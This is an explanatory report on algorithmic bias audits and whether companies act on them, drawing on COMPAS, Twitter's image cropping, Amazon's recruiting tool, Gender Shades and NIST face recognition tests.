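High COMPAS scores in Broward County also exaggerated the risk that women posed relative to men. Among defendants rated high-risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. This was a bias by the standard Northpointe had used to defend the tool on race, that a score should mean the same thing for each group. Northpointe had a remedy, a separate test for women, but ProPublica noted that the county hadn't adopted it.

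More often, the deployer sees the harm but can't change the model. Wisconsin can decide how its staff use COMPAS scores, but the vendor treats the scoring method as a trade secret. Barcelona Activa had the same problem with its recruitment platform. A deployer in this position can complain, restrict how it uses the tool or switch to a competitor, but switching is expensive if its staff and records depend on the software.

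The vendor may not know how its predictions turned out. To find out who had reoffended, ProPublica had to download about 80,000 criminal records and match them to COMPAS scores by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, almost 4% of the matches were wrong. The county already held all these records, but unless a contract requires the customer to share outcomes, the vendor has to do similar work or rely on tests from before release.

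The split also makes it easy for each side to blame the other. A vendor can say that it only supplies a score and that the customer decides how to treat people who score high. The customer can say it bought the tool because the vendor had tested it. Both may be right, but the bias still affects defendants if neither side fixes it.

### Who pays for the fix

A company that corrects a model has to pay engineers to diagnose the problem, test the new version and support customers through the change. Most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. In the earlier hiring example, lowering the cut-off gave 20 more people in group B an interview, but the employer had to conduct 50 more interviews. The employer might gain from finding better staff, but it may never notice that gain because it rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

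Competition makes bias more likely to persist. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues that companies get ahead by releasing products quickly, and that those that neglect safety may win in the short term while society suffers the consequences. A vendor that delays a release to investigate a disparity could lose sales to a competitor that didn't check for one.

Bad publicity can make a company bear some of the harm its biased system causes, but it works better for some products than others. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, the auditor Inioluwa Deborah Raji points out that people can look at a photograph and see what a face recognition system got wrong, whereas biased interest rates are harder to picture. Raji adds that without public understanding, there may be no fine or other legal consequence. A 2019 bill in Congress would have required companies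 to address the biases their audits found, but it never came to a vote.

### Legal reasons not to look, and not to correct

Testing for bias can create evidence against a company. Cathy O'Neil, founder of the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup that companies most often turn down an audit because their lawyers worry that if it finds a problem the company can't fix, "we have lost plausible deniability". People who sue a company in the US can demand its internal documents, so a report describing a disparity might later help prove that managers knew about it.

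One way around this is to have lawyers run the audit. Birhane and colleagues describe a law firm, Luminos.Law, that markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Legal privilege lets a client keep communications with its lawyers from the other side in a lawsuit. The secrecy may make companies more willing to test their systems, but it keeps outsiders from checking whether they acted on the results.

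An employer can lose a disparate impact case over a disparity it never knew about, because disparate impact doesn't depend on intent. But US law on job discrimination allows punitive damages only when the discrimination was intentional, and a plaintiff could use a report that managers read and ignored to argue that it was. Finding a bias and not fixing it is therefore probably the worst legal position, so a company that doubts it can fix a bias has some reason not to look for one.

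Correcting a bias can create legal risks. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for one of the vacant posts. The city said it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, but the court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost one.

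In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues cited the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as a reason to doubt that a company could lawfully correct an algorithm after seeing its results by race. The law professor Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that this reads the ruling too broadly. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam, which harmed identifiable people who had already taken it. An employer that revises its model for future applicants takes away nothing that anyone has already earned, and Kim argues that the law favours such voluntary efforts.

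Kim argues that an employer could retrain a model on better data, or drop an input that disadvantages a group without predicting performance, as long as the new model applies the same rule to every applicant. Separate cut-offs for each race would still be illegal. This distinction seems sensible, but *Ricci* was about a written exam, so lawyers can still argue over how it applies to retraining. The federal retreat from disparate impact may also make employers more cautious, because it is harder to justify a correction by the risk of a disparate-impact suit when that risk is lower.

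The rules differ outside hiring. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, objected that COMPAS took gender into account, but the state's highest court allowed it. A separate test for women would presumably have a good chance of surviving the same challenge. Courts might still reject separate scoring for Black and white defendants, since they judge distinctions by race more strictly than distinctions by sex.

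### Audits that don't ask for a change

Bias sometimes persists partly because auditors report a disparity without asking anyone to fix it. Birhane and colleagues found that academic auditors rarely demanded concrete changes and usually aimed to publish. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts used some form of the word "bias", but only 14% mentioned "accountability". For audits of datasets, the figures were 39.1% and 9%.

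Counting words in abstracts is a crude way to measure an auditor's intentions. The sample also came from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, and some audits take years to have an effect. Still, the paper's comparison with other kinds of auditor supports the same conclusion. It rates journalists' audits as having the most impact, citing a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients and was abolished. The campaigning law group Foxglove helped to stop the UK government from using algorithms to grade school exams and sort visa applications.

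These auditors named a target and, in Foxglove's case, took legal action with a specific demand. Birhane and colleagues think such choices matter more than the timing of an audit or whether the auditor works inside the company, where staff may struggle to persuade managers to act. That seems plausible, although successful cases are also the most likely to be documented. Publicity and a named target weren't enough with COMPAS. Wisconsin still uses the tool, even though Birhane and colleagues call ProPublica's audit of it a canonical work for the whole field.

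### Correcting a system while it runs

If a company does accept a finding, it may have to act before it can build a new model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues that deployed systems need corrections too quickly for full retraining. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to intervene in a running system instead.

The company first has to notice the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two widely used open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, test a model at a single point in time. Amazon sells a service that recalculates bias measures on live data and sends an alert if the result for any period falls outside a set range. The paper proposes an open alternative that adds up small excesses across periods. Suppose a company tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, but the actual gap is 6 points every month. An alarm set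 at 10 points would never go off, but one that adds up the extra point each month and triggers at a total of 5 would go off in the fifth month.

The next step is to change individual decisions as they are made. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes software that does this, called a shield, which sits between the model and the people it judges. Earlier shields guaranteed that a sequence of decisions would be fair at fixed intervals. The new ones make fairness highly likely over short periods and guarantee it in the long run. In US hiring, though, a shield that changed an applicant's result because of race or sex could violate the 1991 ban on adjusting scores, even if it worked well.

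Another approach sends doubtful cases to a person. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) derives rules that identify the kinds of input on which a model discriminates, then holds matching cases for human review. The rules reduced discriminatory decisions in every test, with only a few unnecessary referrals and without anyone retraining the model. But the company needs enough reviewers, and they have to be less biased than the model.

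Automatic correction can also fall well short. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a tool that flags decisions that would have been different without the influence of a protected attribute or its obvious stand-ins. When the researchers reversed every flagged decision in a standard set of census data, the impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race. On the COMPAS data, it rose only from 0.645 to 0.703. All three ratios remained below 0.8. In the census data, the remaining disparity came through features such as education and hours worked, which differ between groups but which the tool treated as merit. The researchers therefore recommend using the tool to select decisions for human review rather than to correct them automatically.

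## Do companies act on what their own audits find?

Companies sometimes change or drop a system after their own staff find a bias, but the people who find it can rarely order a fix. Product teams and executives usually make that decision, and they also have deadlines to meet.

### Where an internal audit could stop a release

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage procedure for auditing a system before launch. A dedicated team of employees checks the system against the company's own stated principles. The paper illustrates the stages with two imaginary projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

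In the first stage, scoping, the product team gives the auditors a description of what it wants to build and the principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which cover who might be harmed and how badly. The photo booth will at worst annoy or exclude some customers, while the screening tool could separate a family that would have recovered or miss a child who later dies.

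In the mapping stage, the auditors list everyone involved and interview the engineers. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a product could fail. The smile detector, for instance, might fail for people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

The next stage is artifact collection, in which the auditors check the project's documents against a checklist. These include a datasheet, which explains where the data came from, and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it. This gives them some power to delay the audit, because their review can't begin until the checklist is complete. But a late audit delays the launch only if the company requires an audit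 before every launch.

In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs designed to make the system fail and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and draw up a mitigation plan with the engineers. The company in the example might retrain the smile detector on more diverse faces and make the automatic trigger optional before approving it. The child abuse project "may be stalled or even cancelled", but the paper doesn't specify who would cancel it. Leadership can review the mitigation plan when deciding about deployment.

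The audit procedure from Raji and colleagues lets auditors demand paperwork and show executives a bad result, but it doesn't give them a veto or set a pass mark. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity a system has to be, but say only that the field could develop standards like those in safety engineering. Until it does, an executive can call almost any gap acceptable. The researchers also warn that internal auditors share their employer's interests, so an audit can turn into reputation management.

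### Who decides in practice

Testing for bias inside companies has become more routine since that procedure appeared. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident. Some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases on their own initiative. Studies published since 2023 describe specialist jobs, dedicated testing pipelines and teams that look for bias in training data while still defining the problem. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

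A few of the studies looked at finance, human resources and health care, where discrimination law already applies. They found that companies in these fields often required fairness testing on paper but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the right expertise to do it.

Most of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the studies show more about how people in companies see their work than about whether the products changed.

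For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people at seven big technology companies in 2022. All of them built recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that users see. All 11 said their company had a fairness team, but it typically got involved only once the model was running on real users. Most of the engineers said they could choose whether to act on the team's feedback. One said that if the fairness team wanted a single input removed, "normally we will simply do it", but that a request involving a lot of work would need a broader discussion. The engineers worried mainly about problems such as outages, and didn't regard unfairness as a comparable emergency.

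The legal team had more influence. It came in at the start, reviewed the engineers' requests for data and told them which attributes they couldn't use. The engineers overwhelmingly spoke well of the legal team and didn't seem to resent these limits. A fairness team that had to approve each launch might get similar cooperation, although lawyers can point to a law. Eleven interviews from 2022 can't show how common this arrangement is now.

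More recent publications also describe fairness losing out to other goals. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 people, who often gave fairness lower priority than the model's effectiveness, delivery deadlines and software features. Six described fairness as negotiable, and four as a core value. Eleven used standard performance measures as a stand-in for fairness, which can hide the problem. For example, if a model is right for 95% of the people in a group that makes up four-fifths of its users, and for 70% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 90%. That may look good enough to launch despite the gap of 25 percentage points between the two groups' error rates.

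For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners, who described having to justify fairness work in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. Several wanted outside rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, because their companies' own standards were vague and unevenly enforced. Earlier research cited by Yan and colleagues found that people who want support for this work often have to tie it to a business or product goal. That may work when a fairer product would also attract more customers, but it helps less when the fix would reduce the time people spend on the site or delay a promised feature.

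### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter is a rare case where outsiders can follow an internal audit from complaint to product change. In 2018 it began using a model to crop photos in people's timelines. The model, trained on records of where people look in pictures, gave each point in a photo a saliency score, an estimate of how much that point would draw the eye. Twitter then positioned the crop around the highest-scoring point.

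In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that Twitter's image cropping favoured his face over his Black colleague's. Other users tried their own photos, including one of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell in which the preview showed McConnell. Twitter replied that its testing hadn't found evidence of racial or gender bias, according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020).

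The test behind that reply was small. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that, before launch, the company combined two faces from different groups in one image and recorded which face had the highest-scoring point, repeating this 200 times for each pair of groups. With 200 trials, a model with no preference could easily choose one group anywhere from 43% to 57% of the time by chance. If the model really chose white faces 54% of the time, as Twitter's next study found, a test of that size would miss the bias about four times in five.

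Three Twitter employees wrote that next study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and ethnic group, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they joined a random photo from each group side by side and ran the cropping model on the combined image. They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point. An unbiased model would crop to each group half the time.

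| Comparison | Group favoured | How often the model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The first four rows are calculated from the differences Twitter reported in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). In a hiring tool, the overall racial gap would have passed the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.85 (46 ÷ 54), but the gap between men and women would have failed, with a ratio of 0.72.

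Users had also complained that the model cropped photos of women to their bodies. The researchers checked 100 photos each of women and men and found that at most three crops per group missed the head. Those crops usually centered on something like a number on a sports shirt.

The researchers only partly explained the racial gap. When they scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white women over Black women faded and the model favoured Black men over white men. This suggests that the whole image affects the scores. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which may have made lighter skin stand out, though Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative. In an informal test of 92 images on white backgrounds, a Twitter user had found the opposite preference, for Black faces. Yee and colleagues also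 note that the crop follows only the single highest score, so if two faces score almost equally, it favours the slightly higher one every time somebody posts the photo.

"Image Cropping on Twitter" discusses several fixes, such as choosing a crop at random with probability proportional to the model's scores, or letting users pick from a few crops. It recommends showing the whole photo wherever possible. Even if the model had chosen every group equally often, it would still have decided how people appeared in their own posts, and it couldn't account for what a particular crop might imply.

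Twitter probably began moving away from automatic cropping because of public complaints, though Gizmodo (2022) credited the study with ending the practice. Twitter had already promised to rely less on the cropping model in October 2020, when it still maintained that its tests showed no bias. The researchers collected their photos the following month. Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021, and in May it launched them for everyone on its phone apps and published the study's results. The study showed that the complaints were justified and gave Twitter a reason to drop the crop instead of adjusting the model.

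The withdrawal was also incomplete. Long or wide photos still needed some kind of crop, and the website had not yet switched to uncropped photos. A spokesperson said that decommissioning the algorithm was still "a work in progress", according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

### The bias bounty and the end of the team

Kyra Yee, who co-wrote the study, thought it was too narrow because it reduced race to Black and white. Her team, which worked on machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, therefore invited the public to look for more problems. From July 30 to August 6, 2021, anyone could examine the cropping code and submit evidence of harm. Twitter awarded $7,000 in prizes, according to Tech Brew (2021).

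Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500 for showing that the model favoured faces that were young, slim and light-skinned. Other winners found that it rarely focused on people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic in memes and emojis with lighter skin. The runner-up also found that it cropped out elderly people, according to 9to5Mac. Of these biases, Twitter's own study had tested only for skin colour.

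The contest's scoring gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this discouraged entrants from studying small groups, such as transgender people, who can suffer some of the worst harms.

Twitter's team had about four weeks to organise the contest and needed executive support. Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, first got approval from the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal. Her colleague Jutta Williams then had to settle questions from the legal, security, marketing and budget teams, and told Tech Brew that reminding people of Agrawal's support helped. It also helped that the code was already public, so Twitter had few trade secrets to lose, and that the company had begun retiring the model, so new findings threatened its reputation more than its product plans. The contest still drew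 bad headlines. NBC News called the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic, and such coverage may discourage other companies from holding similar contests.

The team lost its influence when Twitter changed owners. According to Business Insider, six former employees told Wired that the team had hurried to publish its research before Elon Musk took over because they feared he would cut the team. In November 2022, about a week after the takeover, Twitter laid off all but one of the team's members, one of them reported at the time. The company could still change its algorithms, but it had lost most of the people whose job was to audit them.

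### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon abandoned a biased recruiting system before using it widely, although bias wasn't the only reason. Dastin (2018) based *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* on accounts from five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, to score applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

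By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers edited the models to ignore the terms they had found. But the models handled some 50,000 terms, so nobody could be sure that others weren't also biasing the scores.

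Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, more than a year after finding the bias. By then executives had lost hope in the project. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. An employer has little reason to keep such a tool even if it treats men and women equally. Amazon didn't face the harder decision of whether to drop a tool that picked good engineers but unfairly rejected women.

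Accounts differ on whether the tool affected real applicants. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations. Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. One source said a new team was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

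### What companies publish about their own tests

Neither case shows an internal bias test delaying a launch. Twitter's early test found nothing, and Amazon's tool never reached a full launch.

Developers of language models now publish some of their bias tests in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. In 2025, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included results on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, one might describe a grandfather and a grandson booking a taxi and ask which of them struggled with the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. If the model keeps choosing the grandfather, it is relying on a stereotype about age.

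A good score on the finished model doesn't show that the developer fixed anything, because the model may never have had the problem. To show that a test led to a fix, a model card would have to give an earlier version's score, explain what engineers changed because of it, and report a retest. Comparing the cards of successive models isn't enough, because developers change many other things between them. A poor score in a card is evidence of openness, but it also means that the developer released the model despite the result.

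Most internal findings never reach the public. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, this is partly why outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible. A company may have legal reasons to keep a bad result quiet. When it does publish, it can choose a flattering level of detail, as pymetrics did by reporting only aggregate results. Outsiders know about Amazon's tool because five people talked to a reporter.

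The missing cases could make companies look either better or worse than they are. Some companies have presumably found a bias and released the system anyway. Others may have found one in testing and retrained the model before anyone outside used it, which is the best result an internal audit can have and the least likely to make the news. Raji and colleagues propose that auditors keep a design history file, with enough documents to reconstruct the key decisions in a system's development. If the company agreed to share the file, an outsider could use it to check whether the bias was fixed before release.

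## Does publicly naming companies lead them to fix their products?

In 2018 the Gender Shades audit named three companies whose software often misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women. All three released better versions within seven months of receiving the results, and a follow-up audit confirmed the improvement. It is harder to show that the publicity caused the improvement, or that naming companies works as well for other products.

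### A test set with enough dark-skinned women

Gender classification software labels a photo of a face as male or female. Developers use it in their products by sending photos to a company's online service. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that 80% of the people in one standard set of test photos and 86% in another had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first set, so a product could get every one of them wrong and still score over 95%.

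The auditors therefore assembled a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the auditors counted the first three types as lighter and the others as darker. They used skin type instead of race because people of the same race can have very different skin tones and countries define races differently. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set, and the other three groups each made up between 23% and 30%.

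In April and May 2017 the auditors ran these photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Microsoft and IBM had large shares of the market. The auditors added Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems developed in Asia and in the West each tend to do better on people from their own region.

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
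|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three products were least accurate on darker-skinned women. Neither the last column nor separate figures for skin type and gender show this. Face++, for example, was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

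The auditors checked whether photo quality explained the pattern, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the photos were consistently good and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Skin colour itself may not be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the products may have been trained on too few examples of certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman. They couldn't determine the cause because they had only black-box access and the companies hadn't described their training data.

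### Telling the companies first

The auditors borrowed their procedure for releasing the results from computer security. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually reports it privately to the company, allows time to confirm and repair it, and then publishes. The delay keeps attackers from learning about the flaw before customers have a fix, and the prospect of publication pressures a company that would otherwise ignore the report.

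On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed. A *New York Times* article named the companies on February 9, 2018. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on February 24 and included updated results for IBM's product, so the audience learned about the problem and the company's response together.

Auditors have less reason than security researchers to keep a finding secret, because publishing a bias doesn't usually help anyone exploit it, and people go on using or facing the faulty product until the finding comes out. But advance notice lets a company check the finding before reporters call and announce a fix on the day it is published. That may make companies less hostile, which matters to auditors who risk being accused of breaking a product's terms of use or even anti-hacking law. The Algorithmic Justice League has since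 published a report on what people who look for algorithmic harms can learn from security disclosure.

Naming several competitors at once probably added to the pressure. If Microsoft had fixed its product and IBM hadn't, IBM's customers could have seen the difference and switched.

### What the follow-up audit found

IBM released a new version 66 days after December 19, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. On August 21, 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photos through the new versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos, two companies the first audit had not covered.

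| | Error for darker women, 2017 | Error for darker women, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 points |

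The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test set, Microsoft's product mistook about 56 for men in 2017 and about four in 2018, while IBM's still got about 46 wrong in 2018. Error rates for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, stayed the same or fell slightly, so none of the companies narrowed the gap by becoming less accurate for that group.

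IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with the auditors' 16.97%. The main difference between the tests was that IBM counted only the photos its software labeled with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted whichever label the software scored as more likely.

Counting only a product's confident answers can make its error rate look much lower. Suppose a product misclassifies 46 of 270 women, or 17%. It is at least 99% confident about 150 of the 270, and it gets five of those 150 wrong. Counting only the confident answers gives an error rate of 3.3% but leaves out the other 120 women. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a 99% cut-off would mostly have excluded the women the product served worst.

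IBM's figure would be fair for a customer who ignores every answer given with less than 99% confidence. That customer would also need to know how many people in each group get no answer, because a product can have equal error rates across groups and still leave one group without an answer far more often. The auditors' method has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it leaves out photos in which the software found no face.

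### Did the naming cause the improvement?

The best evidence that publicly naming the companies led to fixes is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The timing also fits, although it suggests that the private warning mattered too. IBM's 66 days ended on February 23, two weeks after the *New York Times* article, but IBM had probably started work before the article appeared, knowing that the results would come out.

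Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, are a weak comparison group because nobody had measured their products in 2017. Their products were much worse than Microsoft's and Face++'s in 2018, but they may still have improved since the year before. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen about as much as Microsoft's without Amazon being named.

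Amazon and Kairos had also drawn public attention. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had publicly tested Amazon's face recognition, and the head of Kairos had written about Gender Shades in the press. The auditors picked Amazon because it was selling to the police, and Kairos because of its interest in their work. The comparison covers only five companies, none chosen at random, so it can't separate the effect of naming from differences in money, staff or attitude.

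The size of the improvement for darker-skinned women is weaker evidence that public naming worked than it seems. The software already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have shown up mostly among the other groups. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, and competitors were releasing new versions anyway.

The companies might also have tuned their products to this test. The auditors hadn't given the photos to anyone, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild the set from government websites. A company could have trained its product on the same portraits and scored well on the retest without improving much on other dark-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini could have ruled this out by also testing the products on a second balanced set of photos, showing different people.

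Public naming probably sped up the fixes at IBM and Microsoft, but there is no good estimate of how much. For Face++, the timing of the fix is almost the only evidence that naming had an effect. Microsoft also had an unusual link to the Gender Shades audit, because Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, was working at Microsoft Research when it came out.

The circumstances also favoured a fix. The three companies revealed little about their methods, but IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data, and IBM later built a new dataset of faces. Better data made the products more accurate overall, which gave the companies a commercial reason to fix them as well as a reputational one. ProPublica had named Northpointe just as publicly over COMPAS, but the two disagreed about what counted as an error, and the customer kept buying the tool.

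### Why a better gender classifier can still misidentify people

Microsoft nearly closed the error gap in its gender classifier, but that doesn't show that its face recognition was fair, because recognising a person is a different task. A gender classifier assigns one of two labels to a single photo. Recognition software converts each of two photos into a list of numbers, scores how similar the lists are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Training a model to classify gender therefore doesn't train it to tell two women apart.

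Face recognition software can wrongly match photos of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a miss). Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured both errors for NIST, the US government's standards agency, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos from police, visa, immigration and border records.

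False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photos, these rates were highest among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest among people from Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. Some algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training affect these rates.

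The gap arises because nearly every system uses one threshold for everybody. Suppose half of a system's comparisons are between strangers in group A, who falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, and half are between strangers in group B, who falsely match once in 5,000. The overall rate is about one in 9,500, and an operator who sees only that number won't know that the system is 20 times more likely to confuse two people in group B than two people in group A. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches for both groups, but the system would miss more genuine matches.

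Good lighting and a straight pose reduce missed matches, but better cameras won't solve the problem of false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that these occur even in pristine photos, because the algorithm rates different people's faces as similar, possibly because its developer trained it on too few people from the affected group.

Grother and colleagues complained that many people had cited studies of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition, which those studies hadn't tested. They were right, but their own results then gave critics of face recognition better grounds for concern.

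### What years of named results have changed

NIST has tested named products repeatedly, so its results show what happens when publicity continues for years. From 2017, NIST gave developers of one-to-one algorithms, which check whether two photos show the same person, data on how their products performed for different groups. It hoped they would fix the differences. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote only that this "may have happened in some cases". They thought developers who entered the tests were mainly trying to reduce misses overall.

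This suggests that a company will work on the number customers use to compare it with its rivals, and may neglect another number in the same report. NIST now publishes a table of each algorithm's highest and lowest false match rates across groups, and the ratio between them. Idemia used such results in 2022 to advertise its algorithm as more than twice as fair as those of its 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Idemia chose that comparison itself. It was also one of a few developers with no detectable difference in false matches in part of the 2019 test, before the rankings existed. The table may therefore have rewarded Idemia for a product that was already fair, without leading any company to improve its own.

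*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups remained in the latest one-to-one results, even as new algorithms took the lead in accuracy. *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026), a presentation, gives false match rates for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, or about 15 times as often.

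One-to-many searches, which look for a face in a whole database, can have even larger gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example using searches for people who weren't in the database. One algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, and West African women about 19 times as often. With another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

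The makeup of the database accounts for some of this difference. It held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, and a search has more chances to produce a false alarm when the database holds more similar people. If false alarms rise in proportion to those numbers, the 200-fold difference shrinks to about 60-fold. The same correction increases the difference for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold, because the database held only about 11,000 of them.

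The contrast between the two algorithms shows that a large gap is avoidable. Publishing results with company names can therefore help people even if no vendor fixes its product, because buyers can choose the product with the smaller gap. To do so, they have to look at the relevant column of the results and test the product on their own photos, as Grother and colleagues recommend. HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* reports that US Customs and Border Protection responded to the 2019 results by defending its use of face recognition and pointing to the steps it takes to make identification more reliable.

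Software that estimates age from a face has a more encouraging record. NIST also tests these products by name, and *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (Biometric Update, May 2026) reports that the gaps between demographic groups are shrinking among the newest ones. Average error is falling too, so the gaps may be shrinking because the technology is improving rather than because of the publicity.

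### The limits on sales to police

Campaigners and politicians also used Gender Shades to argue that police shouldn't have face recognition at all. Amazon shareholders cited the paper in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to law enforcement, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, were among the first cities to restrict the technology.

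In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing, three companies limited their sales of face recognition. IBM left the market and shut down its service, a little over two years after improving it. Amazon said it would stop police from using its product for at least a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The audits gave critics evidence, but the companies had kept selling for more than two years after Gender Shades, so the protests probably influenced the timing more than the audits did.

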